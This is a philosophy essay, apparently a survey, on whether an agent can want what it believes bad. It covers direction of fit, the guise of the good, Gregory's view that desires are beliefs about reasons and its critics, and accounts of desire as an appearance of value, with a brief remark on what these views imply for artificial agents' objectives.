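# Can an agent want what it believes to be bad? Theories of desire and misaligned objectives in artificial agents

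## Belief, desire and the question of wanting the bad

Desire is the state of mind of wanting something. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether wanting a thing involves seeing it as good. Smokers often want a cigarette while sincerely saying that smoking it would be bad. If wanting a cigarette includes thinking it good to smoke one, a smoker in this position seems to think the same thing both good and bad. If wanting includes no such thought, her desire and her judgment don't contradict each other, and something else must explain why she feels torn.

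Cases like hers raise two questions. The first is whether an agent can want what it believes to be bad and, if so, whether that puts it in conflict with itself. The second is whether an artificial agent, a computer system built to pursue some objective, can pursue a bad objective while its beliefs about the facts are accurate. Arguments about either question easily go wrong when a word, especially "bad", changes meaning partway through, so we define the terms first.

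### Content and direction of fit

A smoker believes there is a packet of cigarettes in the kitchen drawer, and she wants to smoke. Philosophers treat both states as attitudes to a proposition, which they call the content of the attitude. Different attitudes can have the same content. She may believe that she will smoke tonight, want to, or dread it. *The Guise of the Good* (Velleman, 1992) sets out the usual story of how belief and desire together produce action. A man wants to know the time, believes that looking at his watch will tell him, and so looks at his watch.

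Everyday speech tends to hide the content of a desire. "She wants a cigarette" mentions an object, and some philosophers hold that desires really are for objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) presents an argument against this view, using the example of a woman called Nora who wants tea. Presumably she wants to drink some tea soon, so she would not be satisfied by owning a cup she never drank, or by drinking one years from now. Her desire is then for a state of affairs rather than an object. Even this description is incomplete, since Nora will rightly complain if the tea contains arsenic. But it lets us say roughly when a person has got what she wanted, and compare what she wants with what she believes.

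The standard way to distinguish belief from desire is by "direction of fit", a phrase that, according to *Direction of Fit* (Kissine, 2007), owes its popularity mostly to John Searle. The idea behind it comes from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases do not match his own list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they do not match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Beliefs are like the detective's list in that they should match the world, while desires are like the shopper's list in that the world is to match them.

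Turning this picture into a definition has proved hard. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, examine the best-known attempt, by Michael Smith. On Smith's account, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a contrary perception, whereas a desire tends to survive the perception and dispose the person to change things. The smoker who finds the drawer empty stops believing that there are cigarettes in it but still wants one. But a driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to give up her belief that the road is dry, and a fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win but loses that desire as the team starts losing. Smith could answer that the perception must be one the driver accepts as accurate, but accepting it as accurate is itself a belief, so the definition of belief becomes circular.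 Sobel and Copp find a similar circle in the proposal that beliefs *ought* to fit the world and the world *ought* to fit desires. This proposal already relies on the difference between being true and being satisfied, which is what it was meant to explain.

Velleman keeps the contrast between belief and desire but drops the idea that either the attitude or the world must change when the two don't match. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the moon is inhabited regards this as true, in a way, but if nobody lives there, she has made no mistake and nothing about the moon needs to change. On Velleman's view, a person who believes, assumes or fantasises regards a proposition as true, while a person who desires, wishes or hopes regards it as *to be made* true. Evidence regulates belief but not fantasy.

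The two lists still differ, but less follows from the difference than people sometimes suppose. The phrase "direction of fit" leaves open whether regarding something as to be made true amounts to judging it worth making true, and the main theories of desire disagree about this.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

A desire is satisfied when its object comes about. A smoker's desire to smoke is satisfied once she has smoked, whether or not the cigarette did her any good. If her desire also represents smoking as good, it can be accurate or inaccurate, regardless of whether she gets to smoke. For example, a wish to visit a dying friend may be accurate but go unsatisfied because the trains have stopped, while a craving to eat a whole box of chocolates may be satisfied even though it was inaccurate. But if desires don't represent their objects as good or bad, they can only be satisfied or unsatisfied,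 and it makes no sense to call them accurate or inaccurate.

Velleman thinks desire has to track what is attainable (one can wish for the impossible but not desire it), but is not an attempt to get anything right about value. Sergio Tenenbaum, one of the main defenders of the link between desire and the good, presents the opposite picture in his handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*. He compares the role of the good in intention and action with that of truth in belief. A belief is correct only if it is true, and an action succeeds by its own standard only if it is in fact good. Many who accept the comparison extend it to desire.

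### What "bad" can mean

When the smoker says that smoking would be bad, she might mean any of four things. She might mean that it would be bad in some respect, because the curtains will smell, or that it would be bad all things considered, once she has weighed the pleasure against the expense and the cough. She might also mean that it would be bad for her, because of her lungs, or that it would be morally bad, because there is a baby asleep in the room. An act can be bad in one of these senses without being bad in the others. Giving a kidney to a stranger may be bad for the donor but morally admirable, and a filling is bad in one respect, since it hurts, but good on the whole.

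Almost no theory of desire has trouble with a person who wants something bad in any or all of these four senses, provided that she also sees something good in it, like the smoker who says "it's bad, but it would calm me down." Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, remarks that most recent authors frame the issue as whether the agent sees *any* good in what she does. Moral badness is no harder to accommodate. Milton's Satan is the stock example of someone who loves the bad, but Tenenbaum points out that Satan shows no taste for other bad things, such as foul food or badly played music. Perhaps he is attracted only to moral badness and finds something to admire in it.

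The disputed case is stricter. Orsi's survey article, also called *The Guise of the Good*, describes someone who smokes, and wants to, while judging that smoking is bad in every respect, including the pleasure or relief it brings. The dispute is over whether such a person could exist.

The smoker's desire should be a final one, meaning a desire for a thing for its own sake (philosophers often say "intrinsic"). An instrumental desire, for a thing as a means to something else, proves little here, because a means appeals to us on account of its end. A smoker who wants her coat so that she can go to the shop need not see any good in wearing it. Anscombe observed that one can keep asking a person what she wants a thing for until she mentions something that makes it desirable, and then there is no need to ask further. Tenenbaum gives the example of someone pumping water. If the answer is "so that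 it goes another mile south", we can still ask why she wants that, but "so that it reaches children who have no clean water" is a sufficient answer.

Anscombe thought that a person who wanted something but could not say what was good about it was hardly making sense. Her example was a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud, wants it for nothing, and insists that anything can be an object of desire. Tenenbaum (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, concedes that the example is less telling than it looks, because a saucer of mud is not a state of affairs, and perhaps one can no more want it than believe it. Warren Quinn's example is a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, with no interest in music or in anything else a radio might give him. A radio's being on is a state of affairs, so this example avoids the difficulty. Quinn, and others after him, find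 it hard to call this disposition a desire, or to see how it could rationally explain the man's behaviour. An opponent can reply that it is a very odd but coherent desire. Tenenbaum calls this exchange of examples a stalemate, and he seems right, because how one judges the radio case depends a good deal on what one already thinks a desire is.

### Three theses about motives and values

Three claims about wanting and valuing sound alike, and philosophers' examples often tell against one of them and leave the others standing.

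The *guise of the good for desire* is the thesis that whatever an agent desires, she sees as good in some way. The good need not be real, but it must be something other than her wanting the thing. Thomas Hobbes held that people call "good" whatever they desire, which would make the thesis trivially true. The *guise of the good for intentional action* is the thesis that whatever an agent does intentionally, she sees some good in doing. *Motivational internalism* is the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Many authors, including Tenenbaum, restrict motivational internalism to moral judgements.

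The thesis about desire is false if an agent can desire even one thing in which it sees no good. The usual proposed counterexample is Gary Watson's squash player, who is losing badly and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face, though he sees no value at all in doing so. Whether he sees none depends on what "seeing" amounts to, and the theories differ about that. If he shakes hands instead, his case doesn't refute the thesis about action, because he hasn't acted on the desire. It would do so only if he swung the racket intentionally and still saw nothing good in it.

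It is harder to give up the thesis about action while keeping the one about desire. Velleman explains that philosophers usually reach the thesis about action in two steps: a person acts intentionally only when she acts out of a desire, and in desiring an outcome she regards it as having some value. To reject the thesis about action but keep the one about desire, one has to find intentional actions that don't come from desire. Defenders also disagree about which thesis to defend. Joseph Raz applies his to intentions and leaves desires out, and Jennifer Hawkins does roughly the opposite. Gregory, in *The Guise of Reasons* (2013), argues that desire must come first, since if our views about reasons constrain our intentions, they seem to do so through the desires that explain those intentions.

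Internalism, by contrast, would be false if someone sincerely judged that she ought to do something and was not at all moved to do it. The standard candidate for a counterexample to the moral version is the amoralist, who knows that lying is wrong and does not care. A candidate for the broader version is a woman who judges that she ought to answer her sister's letter but is too depressed to be moved at all. Tenenbaum notes that amoralists are not counterexamples to the guise of the good. An amoralist may want only money and comfort, and see good in both. Equally, the squash player might be moved by every duty he acknowledges and still have his violent urge. So the guise of the good could be true and internalism false, or the other way round.

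The ordinary smoker refutes neither. She instead challenges a principle about comparisons that Donald Davidson put forward in his work on weakness of will (acting against one's own judgement of what is best). According to the principle, if an agent judges it better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more. The smoker judges it better to abstain but wants the cigarette more. Davidson granted that this seems to happen all the time, but thought that some natural reading of the principle survived it. Whether or not he was right, a person can want the worse thing more and still see some good in it.

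### Errors of fact and errors of value

Two kinds of belief are relevant to what the smoker wants. She has a factual belief that cigarettes damage the lungs and an evaluative belief that smoking tonight would be bad. She can be wrong about either one and right about the other.

Orsi's example is a writer with tired eyes who goes to the medicine cabinet for eye drops. If he picks up an irritating saline solution by accident, he has made a mistake of fact. If he knowingly chooses a powerful antibiotic and prefers to ignore the side effects, his priorities are wrong, which Orsi calls a mistake of practical rationality. Either way, using the drops made sense to him at the time. It would also have made sense to him if his only reason had been to please his doctor and he thought that a fine reason.

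Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, sets out a strict position on evaluative mistakes. An agent may want a thing that is not good, but only because she wrongly believes it has some desirable feature, never because she is wrong about whether that feature is desirable. If this were right, an agent with accurate factual beliefs could not want something with no good in it, though it could still want something bad on balance, like a thief who correctly expects to enjoy the money. Most present-day defenders of the guise of the good are more permissive. Orsi reports that they let the agent's own conception of the good determine what she sees in a thing, with no special restrictions, so a man may see good in his enemy's destruction without being mistaken about any fact. The difference matters for artificial agents because accurate factual beliefs would rule out worthless objectives on Bond's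 position but not on the permissive one.

### Three views of desire

Three accounts of desire underlie this question. On the first, desires are beliefs about what is good or what there is reason to do. On the second, they are appearances of value, so the thing wanted looks good to the agent whatever she believes about it. Both are forms of *cognitivism about desire*, the view that a desire represents its object as good, or as something there is reason to bring about, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. The third is *non-cognitivism about desire*, the view that a desire has an object but involves no judgement of that object's value. Its most familiar version treats a desire as just a disposition to act. In the *Introduction* to the essay collection *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) complain that philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed this version without arguing for it.

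The three accounts differ on the woman who thinks smoking is entirely bad and wants to smoke anyway. If desires are beliefs about value, her beliefs contradict each other. If desires are appearances of value, she is like someone who sees a stick look bent in water but knows it is straight. If desires involve no judgement of value, she has made no mistake in wanting the cigarette, though she may well wish she did not want it.

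## The view that desires are beliefs about reasons or value

The boldest of the three accounts denies that desire is a separate kind of state from belief. It has roots in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that nobody willingly pursues what he believes to be bad, so anyone who seems to do so has misjudged what is good. The Stoics held that adult humans act only after assenting to the thought that the act is appropriate. Elsewhere, though, Plato allows that appetite can conflict with reason, and most philosophers since Hume have treated belief and desire as distinct.

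The fullest modern defence of the account is Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021). In a short summary with the same title, Gregory (2022) says that to desire something is to believe that one has normative reason to bring it about. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. The calm that a cigarette would bring may be a reason for a smoker to have one, and the harm to her lungs is a reason not to. An earlier paper, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (Gregory, 2017), gives the example of someone who has lost a scarf and believes that he has a reason to buy another today. On this account, that belief is his desire for a scarf, rather than something he has in addition to the desire.

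The reason need not be moral, and the person need not think it strong. He can want to buy a scarf while thinking that he has much more reason to stay at home. Milona, reviewing *Desire as Belief* in *Mind*, reports that Gregory measures the strength of a desire by how weighty the person believes the reason to be. He also reports a comparison with disbelief. A woman who disbelieves that it will rain simply believes that it won't, though "disbelieving" sounds like a special attitude. Wanting, on this account, is likewise ordinary belief with a particular content.

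Gregory argues that one state can be both a belief and a desire. Beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, but a single state can have both directions if they concern different propositions. The smoker's desire represents one proposition as true, that she has a reason to smoke, and another as to be made true, that she smokes. On this view, desires can be inaccurate. Gregory holds that anyone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is wrong about what the two things are worth, whereas Hume thought that this preference need not be contrary to reason. In *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* (2024), which Gregory (2026) reviewed, Allan Hazlett also argues that desires can be accurate or inaccurate.

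### How a belief could move someone to act

Many philosophers find three claims attractive but hard to hold together: that judgements about what we have reason to do are beliefs, that these judgements can motivate us, and that only desires can motivate us. Some give up the first claim and deny that these judgements are beliefs, while others give up the second or third. If desires are beliefs about reasons, all three claims can be true.

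If beliefs about one's reasons can motivate, and only desires can motivate, then those beliefs are desires. Gregory (2017), in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, compares this argument to the inference that H2O is water because H2O can quench thirst and only water can quench thirst. He defends the Humean premise, that only desires can motivate, on the grounds that it is simple and can explain more or less any action. When a man does twenty jumping jacks, for example, we assume that he wants something and believes that jumping jacks will help him get it.

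Motivational internalism, as defined earlier, requires at least some motivation whenever a person judges that she ought to act. Gregory claims only that such a judgement can motivate. A soldier may judge that he has most reason to charge the enemy and not be moved at all. Gregory suggests that desires are related to motivation as beer is to drunkenness. Beer can make people drunk, but it doesn't always do so.

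Milona accepts that beliefs about reasons can motivate but doubts the Humean premise that only desires can. In his example, Cassandra asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. Kunal says that he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but that he thinks he has most reason to help, and they go. His belief seems to motivate him where his weak desire could not. Gregory warns against taking such remarks literally. When Sarah says that there are good reasons to give to charity but "I don't want to", she may mean that she wants *not* to give, which is a second desire rather than the absence of the first. A woman with bad teeth who insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist, because she doesn't want the pain, will still tell the taxi driver that she wants to go there. But Kunal hasn't denied wanting to help. He has said that the desire is weak and that something else is moving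 him. Milona thinks that "want" may have a broad sense, covering anything that moves us towards a goal, and a narrower one that excludes Kunal's belief about his reasons. He allows that the Humean premise may still prevail because of its simplicity. But for a reader who starts out thinking that desires are obviously not beliefs, Kunal's case is evidence against the premise.

A more direct counterexample would be a person who believes she has a reason to do something but has no desire to do it. The depressed woman who judges that she ought to answer her sister's letter isn't one, if Gregory is right that a desire may fail to motivate. She wants to answer it, and is distressed partly because she can't get herself to. Archer, in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, offers a case without such distress. Sam, a psychopath, enjoys torturing small animals. The arguments in a university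 course on the foundations of ethics leave him completely sure that he has a reason to stop, but he has no desire to. Archer points out that the gap between desire and motivation doesn't help much here, because it shows that Sam could have a desire that fails to move him but gives us no reason to think he does.

To find out whether a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to stop, Gregory suggests asking her whether she would prefer to. Sam would prefer to carry on, but he might still have a faint desire to stop that his enjoyment outweighs. A better test would be to offer him another pastime that he would enjoy exactly as much and that hurts no animals. If he were indifferent even then, it is hard to see what his desire to stop could consist in. Gregory's best reply would probably be that Sam has accepted the conclusion of an argument without really taking anything to count in favour of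 stopping. That reply is not absurd, but it makes believing that one has a reason look less like ordinary belief, and the theory was attractive because the two seemed alike.

### Why acting on a desire makes sense

Gregory's second argument is that a desire is more than a disposition to act. If it were only that, acting on a desire would apparently be like the behaviour of Quinn's man, who predictably turns on every radio he finds, though doing so seems to have no point, even to him. As Milona sets it out, the argument begins with Linda, who believes that she has a reason to visit her father. This belief makes visiting him rational to some extent, even if she has a stronger reason to do something else. Desires seem to have the same effect. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, it makes sense for Vernon to buy one in a way that it doesn't for Jordan, even if they would enjoy it equally.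 Gregory explains this parallel by taking Vernon's desire to be a belief of the same kind as Linda's.

Gregory argues in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* (2018) that the fact that desires rationalize actions favours seeing them as beliefs rather than mere appearances of value. A driver may seem to see puddles but believe the road is dry. We judge whether it would be rational for her to brake by what she believes about the road, not by how it looks.

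Milona replies that desires may have less authority than the argument assumes. Suppose a woman strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the money on food for a homeless person. On Gregory's view, she believes she has more reason to buy the latte, so other things being equal it is rational for her to buy it. Milona thinks this ties rationality too closely to the strength of desire. Perhaps her desire makes buying the latte intelligible without making it rational. The objection works only if she can want the latte strongly without believing she has a weighty reason to buy it. Gregory denies that she can, so the example will persuade mainly those who already think this is possible.

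### Whether desires follow the evidence

Someone deciding whether to accept a spare plane ticket to China finds out whether they want to go by thinking about considerations for and against going, such as the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory takes this as evidence that the desire is a belief. He adds two cases in which his desires followed his beliefs about a film rather than how its trailer made it look. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* made it look thrilling, but he had heard that it was terrible and didn't much want to see it. The trailer for *The King's Speech* made it look excruciatingly dull, but he had heard that it was wonderful and went to some trouble to see it.

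Philosophers have often held that reasoning can change what we want as a means but not what we want for its own sake. Gregory's book challenges this with the example of the desire for health. Many people want to be healthy, though it isn't settled whether they want health for itself or for what it makes possible, and they can settle this by reasoning. He concludes that reasoning can affect desires of every kind.

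McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, objects that this view makes desires seem more responsive to evidence than they are. A woman who wants a third coffee before noon may lose the desire when she remembers that it would make her feel sick, but she may also go on wanting it. We expect people to give up a belief at once when they get strong evidence against it, but we don't expect them to give up a craving so promptly. If desires were beliefs, we would be making a systematic mistake by treating them so differently.

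Gregory can point out that people also keep beliefs against the evidence, and McCormack agrees that the difference is one of degree. McCormack also anticipates the reply that beliefs about reasons are especially prone to irrationality, and more so when they carry a disposition to act. But Gregory explained how reasoning controls desire by identifying desire with belief. If the disposition makes desires more stubborn than other beliefs about reasons, he needs to explain how reasoning controls the disposition.

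McCormack's own view is that a desire is something like a perception of value, and that evidence affects it indirectly. The woman remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, imagines the coffee mixed with mint, and it stops looking good to her. Gregory had argued that appearances don't respond to testimony or deliberation, and elsewhere that when beliefs do change what we see, they don't do so rationally. If you tell a nervous walker that there are no snakes about, the mention of snakes may make the vines look like snakes. McCormack replies that new information can also improve what we see. A visitor to a eucalyptus forest takes the round-leaved saplings for a different species from the tall trees, but once a friend explains that the leaves change shape as the trees grow, she sees the saplings as young eucalyptuses.

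Neither side's examples cover every kind of desire. Gregory's examples are films he has not yet seen, and a friend's report is better evidence about them than a trailer. The coffee drinker's craving depends on habit and on how her body feels, and it often outlasts her change of mind. A theory that fits the first kind of desire still has to explain the second. Gregory can also ask McCormack to explain how an appearance that changes with testimony and inference differs from a belief.

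### Why reasons and not goodness

Older versions of the view identify desiring a thing with believing it good. Gregory replaced the belief about goodness with a belief about reasons, because some people seem to want what they don't think good at all. Jonathan Dancy imagines a father who has promised his children that he will tie his right shoelace first on alternate days if they do their homework without fuss. Today he ought to tie the right one first, and he may want to, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Joseph Raz describes a miner who votes against closing the pit with no hope of saving it, and who says his vote is "just principles". Both men would readily say they have a reason for what they do.

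Gregory's own example, Jeff, is more disturbing. After a bitter argument with his partner, Jeff feels guilty and longs to destroy a project he has worked on for years. One could insist that he sees some good in doing so, but it would be bad for him and help nobody, and Gregory finds it hard even to name the good. One could instead say that Jeff's desires invert his values, so that he wants to destroy the project because doing so is bad. This would undermine the analogy between desire and belief, since nobody can believe something because it is false. Gregory suggests that Jeff thinks it fitting for his project to be destroyed, and so believes that he has a reason to make things worse. Gregory likewise takes Milton's Satan to believe that he has reason to promote the bad, not merely to put one good, such as liberty, above another.

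The view that desires are beliefs about reasons also helps explain Velleman's point that we can wish for the impossible but not desire it. If nobody can have a reason to do what he cannot do, we should expect this limit. The view that desires are beliefs about goodness doesn't explain it, because impossible things can be good.

Some philosophers hold that for an action to be good is simply for there to be reasons to do it, or that its goodness gives us those reasons. If either is right, it may seem to make no difference whether we call desires beliefs about goodness or beliefs about reasons. Gregory replies that his thesis concerns what people believe, and people may be wrong about how goodness and reasons are connected. If Dancy's father really ought to tie the right lace first, perhaps doing so is good in some way, but he can still believe that it isn't.

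The advantage is clearest with the father and the miner, who would state their reasons if asked. It is less clear with Johnny, another of Raz's characters, who sits in the bath, says "I am a fish" and slaps the water. Gregory complains that crediting Johnny with seeing some good in this, merely because he wants to do it, would make the guise of the good empty. But Gregory credits Johnny with believing he has a very weak reason, even though Johnny may say he did it for no real reason, so the same complaint seems to apply to Gregory's own view.

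If desires are beliefs about reasons rather than value, an agent can want to do something it believes is bad in every respect, as long as it believes it has a reason to do it. But it cannot consistently want something that it believes it has no reason to bring about.

### The smoker who sees no reason to smoke

Gregory can easily describe the ordinary smoker, who believes that she has some reason to smoke, because it would calm her, and more reason not to, because it is expensive and bad for her. These beliefs are consistent, just as believing that a flat is cheap is consistent with believing that it is damp. She has two desires that she can't satisfy together, and if she lights the cigarette, the weaker desire has moved her more than it should have.

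But suppose the smoker wants a cigarette while sincerely denying that she has any reason to smoke. She says that it wouldn't calm her, that she wouldn't enjoy it, and that there is no other reason to do it. Gregory can doubt that she has described her beliefs correctly, because people often deny having a reason when they mean that it is too slight to mention. A mother with an urge to drown her screaming baby will say that there is no reason to do it, though she knows that it would stop the noise. Gregory makes a similar point about T. M. Scanlon, who describes himself as longing for a new computer while judging that he has no reason to buy one. Scanlon would presumably agree that he should have the computer if it were free and no trouble to get, so he does see some reason to have it. Likewise, if the smoker would see some point in smoking a free cigarette that did her no harm, she has probably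 overstated her denial.

If the smoker sees no reason to smoke, Gregory can doubt that she wants to. He distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, which usually accompanies it. Someone on a religious fast may be hungry and not want food, and a guest may want to eat out of politeness without being hungry. Similarly, the smoker may have an unpleasant feeling, or a drive like the one Gregory thinks may partly explain a heroin addict's behaviour, without wanting to smoke. Some addicts do describe themselves like this. But Gregory needs a way to recognise a drive other than by the absence of a belief about reasons, or no craving could count against his theory.

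The remaining possibility is that she has contradictory beliefs. People often do, especially when they hold a sweeping theory. Gregory discusses ascetics who believe that pleasure gives them no significant reasons and then give in to a particular pleasure. They may still believe that the pleasure of eating the cake in front of them gives them a significant reason to eat it. This also partly answers an objection from Archer. He imagines someone who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody has any reason to do what is morally wrong, and who is briefly tempted to sabotage a colleague's project out of resentment. Archer thinks that this person is not irrational merely for being tempted, whereas on Gregory's view she has inconsistent beliefs. But since her denial comes from a general theory, it would not be very surprising if she had not revised her belief about the particular case to match.

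Milona gives a case that is harder to explain in this way. On a hot day, a man sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie, and he feels strongly drawn to drink it. He knows that it is paint and would taste awful, and he is convinced that he has no reason to drink it. His denial is about this particular vat, so the conflict isn't between a general theory and a particular belief. He isn't merely thirsty either, because the look of the paint attracts him. If he also believed that he had a weighty reason to drink it, he would be wildly incoherent, and he doesn't seem to be. Milona would call his state a desire in which the paint seems worth drinking to him although he believes that it isn't. Gregory can deny that it is a desire on the ground that his theory is better overall, and Milona admits that this would be reasonable. The case still counts against Gregory's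 theory, because the paint seems to tempt the man much as things tempt people who want them.

### Babies and cats

Babies and cats can want milk, but they don't seem to have beliefs about reasons. Gregory offers two replies. We might allow that a cat has such beliefs in a minimal form, just as it may have a minimal idea of milk without knowing that milk comes from mammals. Or we might say that it has drives rather than desires. A theory of desire doesn't have to take all talk of wanting literally, since we also say that a car doesn't want to start.

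In the book, Gregory takes a middle position on whether animals have desires. He holds that a state is a belief about reasons because of its role in a person's thinking. It responds to beliefs about what is good and about which means serve which ends, and it leads to motivation and to further beliefs about reasons. Many animals have states that play part of this role, so they have something like desires. This lets Gregory avoid crediting cats with a grasp of reasons, but he must also deny that adult human desires are the same primitive states with reasoning added. That will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks a hungry baby wants milk in exactly the sense in which its mother wants coffee.

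### Whether judgements about reasons are desires instead

If desires and beliefs about one's reasons are the same thing, one might think that the desires are basic and the judgements are not really beliefs. Gregory calls the view that all normative judgements are desires "conativism". Its supporters use much the same argument from motivation that he does, but they need the premise that *all* normative judgements can motivate, which he argues is false.

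Jane judges that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present. This judgement alone doesn't move her to do anything. If she also thinks that she ought to help people do their duty, she may go shopping with him, but then she is moved by a judgement about what she herself ought to do. She also need not want Jeff to do what he ought to do. If she is an egoist who thinks that people should look after only themselves, she will judge that Jeff ought to exploit her whenever it benefits him, but she will hope that he doesn't.

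A conativist might answer that Jane's judgement is a desire to blame Jeff if he fails to act. But she can judge that he would be wise to buy new running shoes without caring whether he does or whether anyone scolds him. Allan Gibbard proposes, more ingeniously, that her judgement is something like a desire about what to do if she were Jeff, in exactly his circumstances. Gregory doubts that everyday judgements concern such remote possibilities. A small boy who thinks that girls aren't supposed to have short hair hasn't first imagined being a girl. The proposal also has trouble distinguishing the judgement that Jeff ought to do something from the judgement that Jane ought to do it if she were in his place. People sometimes change their minds about others by asking what they themselves ought to do in the same position, and they couldn't make that inference if the two judgements were the same.

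Negation causes a further difficulty, which is part of the Frege–Geach problem. When Jane judges that it is not the case that she ought to drink tea, she need not want to drink it or want not to drink it. Her judgment is also more than the absence of a desire to drink tea, since someone who has never thought about tea lacks that desire too. Gregory's theory does not have to treat her judgment as a desire, because he counts as desires only beliefs that one has a reason to do something.

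These arguments refute the claim that every normative judgement is a desire. They don't show that first-person judgements about reasons are beliefs, and a conativist could still claim that only those judgements are desires. That conativist would then have to explain how Jane can disagree with Jeff about what he ought to do, if his judgement is a desire and hers is some other state.

Gregory mentions a milder position that the argument from motivation supports equally well. It holds that some desires are beliefs about reasons, while others, which he calls brute, involve no normative belief. The smoker who sees no reason to smoke could then have a brute desire for a cigarette without contradicting herself, and babies and cats could want milk. But Gregory's explanation of why it makes sense to act on a desire would not cover brute desires. Someone who acted on one might be no more able to see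 a point in what he did than the man with the radios.

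## The view that desires are appearances of value

Even if a desire isn't a belief, it could be an appearance of value rather than a mere push towards something. On this view, the thing a person wants looks good to her whatever she believes about it. The standard comparison is with the Müller-Lyer illusion, which uses two horizontal lines of the same length. The first has an ordinary arrowhead on each end, and the second has a pair of strokes on each end that open outwards, like the tail of an arrow. The second line looks longer, even to a person who has just measured both and knows that they are equal. Her beliefs aren't contradictory, because she doesn't believe that the second line is longer.

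On this view, the smoker who thinks smoking entirely bad is in the same position, because smoking looks good to her although she believes that it isn't. Her desire and her belief can't both be accurate, so if she is right about smoking, her desire misrepresents it, even if she satisfies it. But she has not contradicted herself. Tenenbaum uses the illusion in this way to explain Watson's squash player, to whom smashing the racket into his opponent's face looks good even though he knows there is no value in it. Drinking red paint likewise looks good to the man who longs to do it.

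### Desire as a kind of perception

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1987 that desire is a kind of perception of value. The proposal would explain why people cite their desires as reasons. A woman who sees rain on the window has some reason to believe that it is raining. Likewise, if wanting to swim is a way of perceiving that a swim would be good, then when she says "I want to", she gives some reason to swim.

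Graham Oddie goes further, holding that values exist independently of us and that desires are our experience of them. One difficulty is that we perceive what is there, but usually want what hasn't happened yet. Oddie's answer, as Lauria and Deonna summarise it, is that a desire can represent a value even if the value doesn't exist or the person doesn't believe in it. On this view, Juliet's longing for Kyoto is the experience of Kyoto appearing good to her.

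Oddie supports this with an argument about goodness. Many philosophers analyse the good as what it is fitting to favour. But suppose a demon will torture you unless you favour a saucer of mud. You now have an excellent reason to favour the mud, though it is no better than before. Oddie responds that favouring a thing, in the relevant sense, must involve representing it as valuable. The demon's threat then gives you a reason to get yourself into that state but doesn't make the state accurate. He also thinks that judgements of value need a source in experience that isn't itself a belief about value, and that desires can be this source.

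Someone who doubts that we experience value will think this last step needs more argument. We know how light from a line reaches the eye, and we can check what we see with a ruler, but nobody has a comparable account of how Juliet could perceive the goodness of Kyoto. Still, one can accept that desires are appearances of value without accepting Oddie's realism about values, because people can seem to see something, such as a ghost, whether or not it exists.

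### Appearances and verdicts

Tenenbaum is more interested in how a desire leads to action than in how we detect value. He compares desire to perceptual appearance, and intention to belief. When one plank looks longer to a carpenter, he has not yet concluded that it is longer. Once he does, he has a belief. Similarly, when hitting his opponent looks good to the squash player, he has not yet concluded that it is good. If he forms the intention to swing, he has concluded that swinging is good.

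In Tenenbaum's version this verdict is not a belief, so a student who watches a whole season of a series instead of revising for an exam can still believe that it would be better to revise. Tenenbaum compares her to someone who accepts a conclusion on evidence they know to be undermined. A carpenter who measures two planks, finds them equal, and then trims the one that looks longer makes a similar mistake. The student and the carpenter are at fault for acting on how things look to them, though not for the appearance itself.

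### Hawkins and the exhausted mother

Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, returns to Watson's example of the exhausted mother with an urge to drown her screaming baby. If we say, with Gregory, that the mother sees a reason in the quiet that would follow, then on Hawkins's view we are describing a different desire. A desire for quiet would be satisfied if the baby fell asleep, but this mother is briefly tempted, to her own horror, to drown the baby.

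If desire is like perception, she can want this without believing it good. But Hawkins objects to the comparison. On the usual understanding, a person who sees a chocolate bar in a lunchbox uses the same concepts as a person who believes one is there. If desire makes things look good in the same way, nobody can want anything without having the concept of goodness, yet toddlers who can barely talk want things.

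Her solution borrows from research on infants. Babies stare in surprise when one solid object seems to pass through another, so they evidently have expectations about objects, though they can't reflect on whether those expectations are correct. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez concludes that they have only a forerunner of the concept of an object. He also suggests that adult vision continues to sort scenes into objects in this early way, independently of what we think about them.

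Hawkins suggests that feeling works similarly. She proposes that, for an adult, judging a thing good is judging that there is a reason to respond to it favourably, for example by pursuing or protecting it. A toddler can't make that judgement, but she may feel that drinking the juice in front of her makes sense, and this feeling is a primitive way of taking the juice to be good. Her parents say "isn't that juice good?", and she connects the word "good" with the feeling. Later they tell her that the broccoli is good, which baffles her, and she begins to grasp that there can be reasons she doesn't feel. These feelings, which Hawkins calls evaluative impressions, continue into adult life, where they sometimes conflict with what she thinks. A desire is an evaluative impression of something one doesn't yet have or hasn't yet done.

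For a moment, then, drowning the baby feels to the mother like the natural thing to do, although she never believes there is any real reason to do it. The account also fits sillier desires. Frances, a badger in a children's book, likes to make her lunch "come out even" by taking exactly as many bites of pickle as of sandwich. She couldn't say what is worthwhile about this, and it would be odd to say she has a belief about it, but it strikes her as a good thing to do. Slapping the water in his bath could strike Johnny as good in the same way, whereas Gregory had to say that Johnny believes there is a very weak reason to do it.

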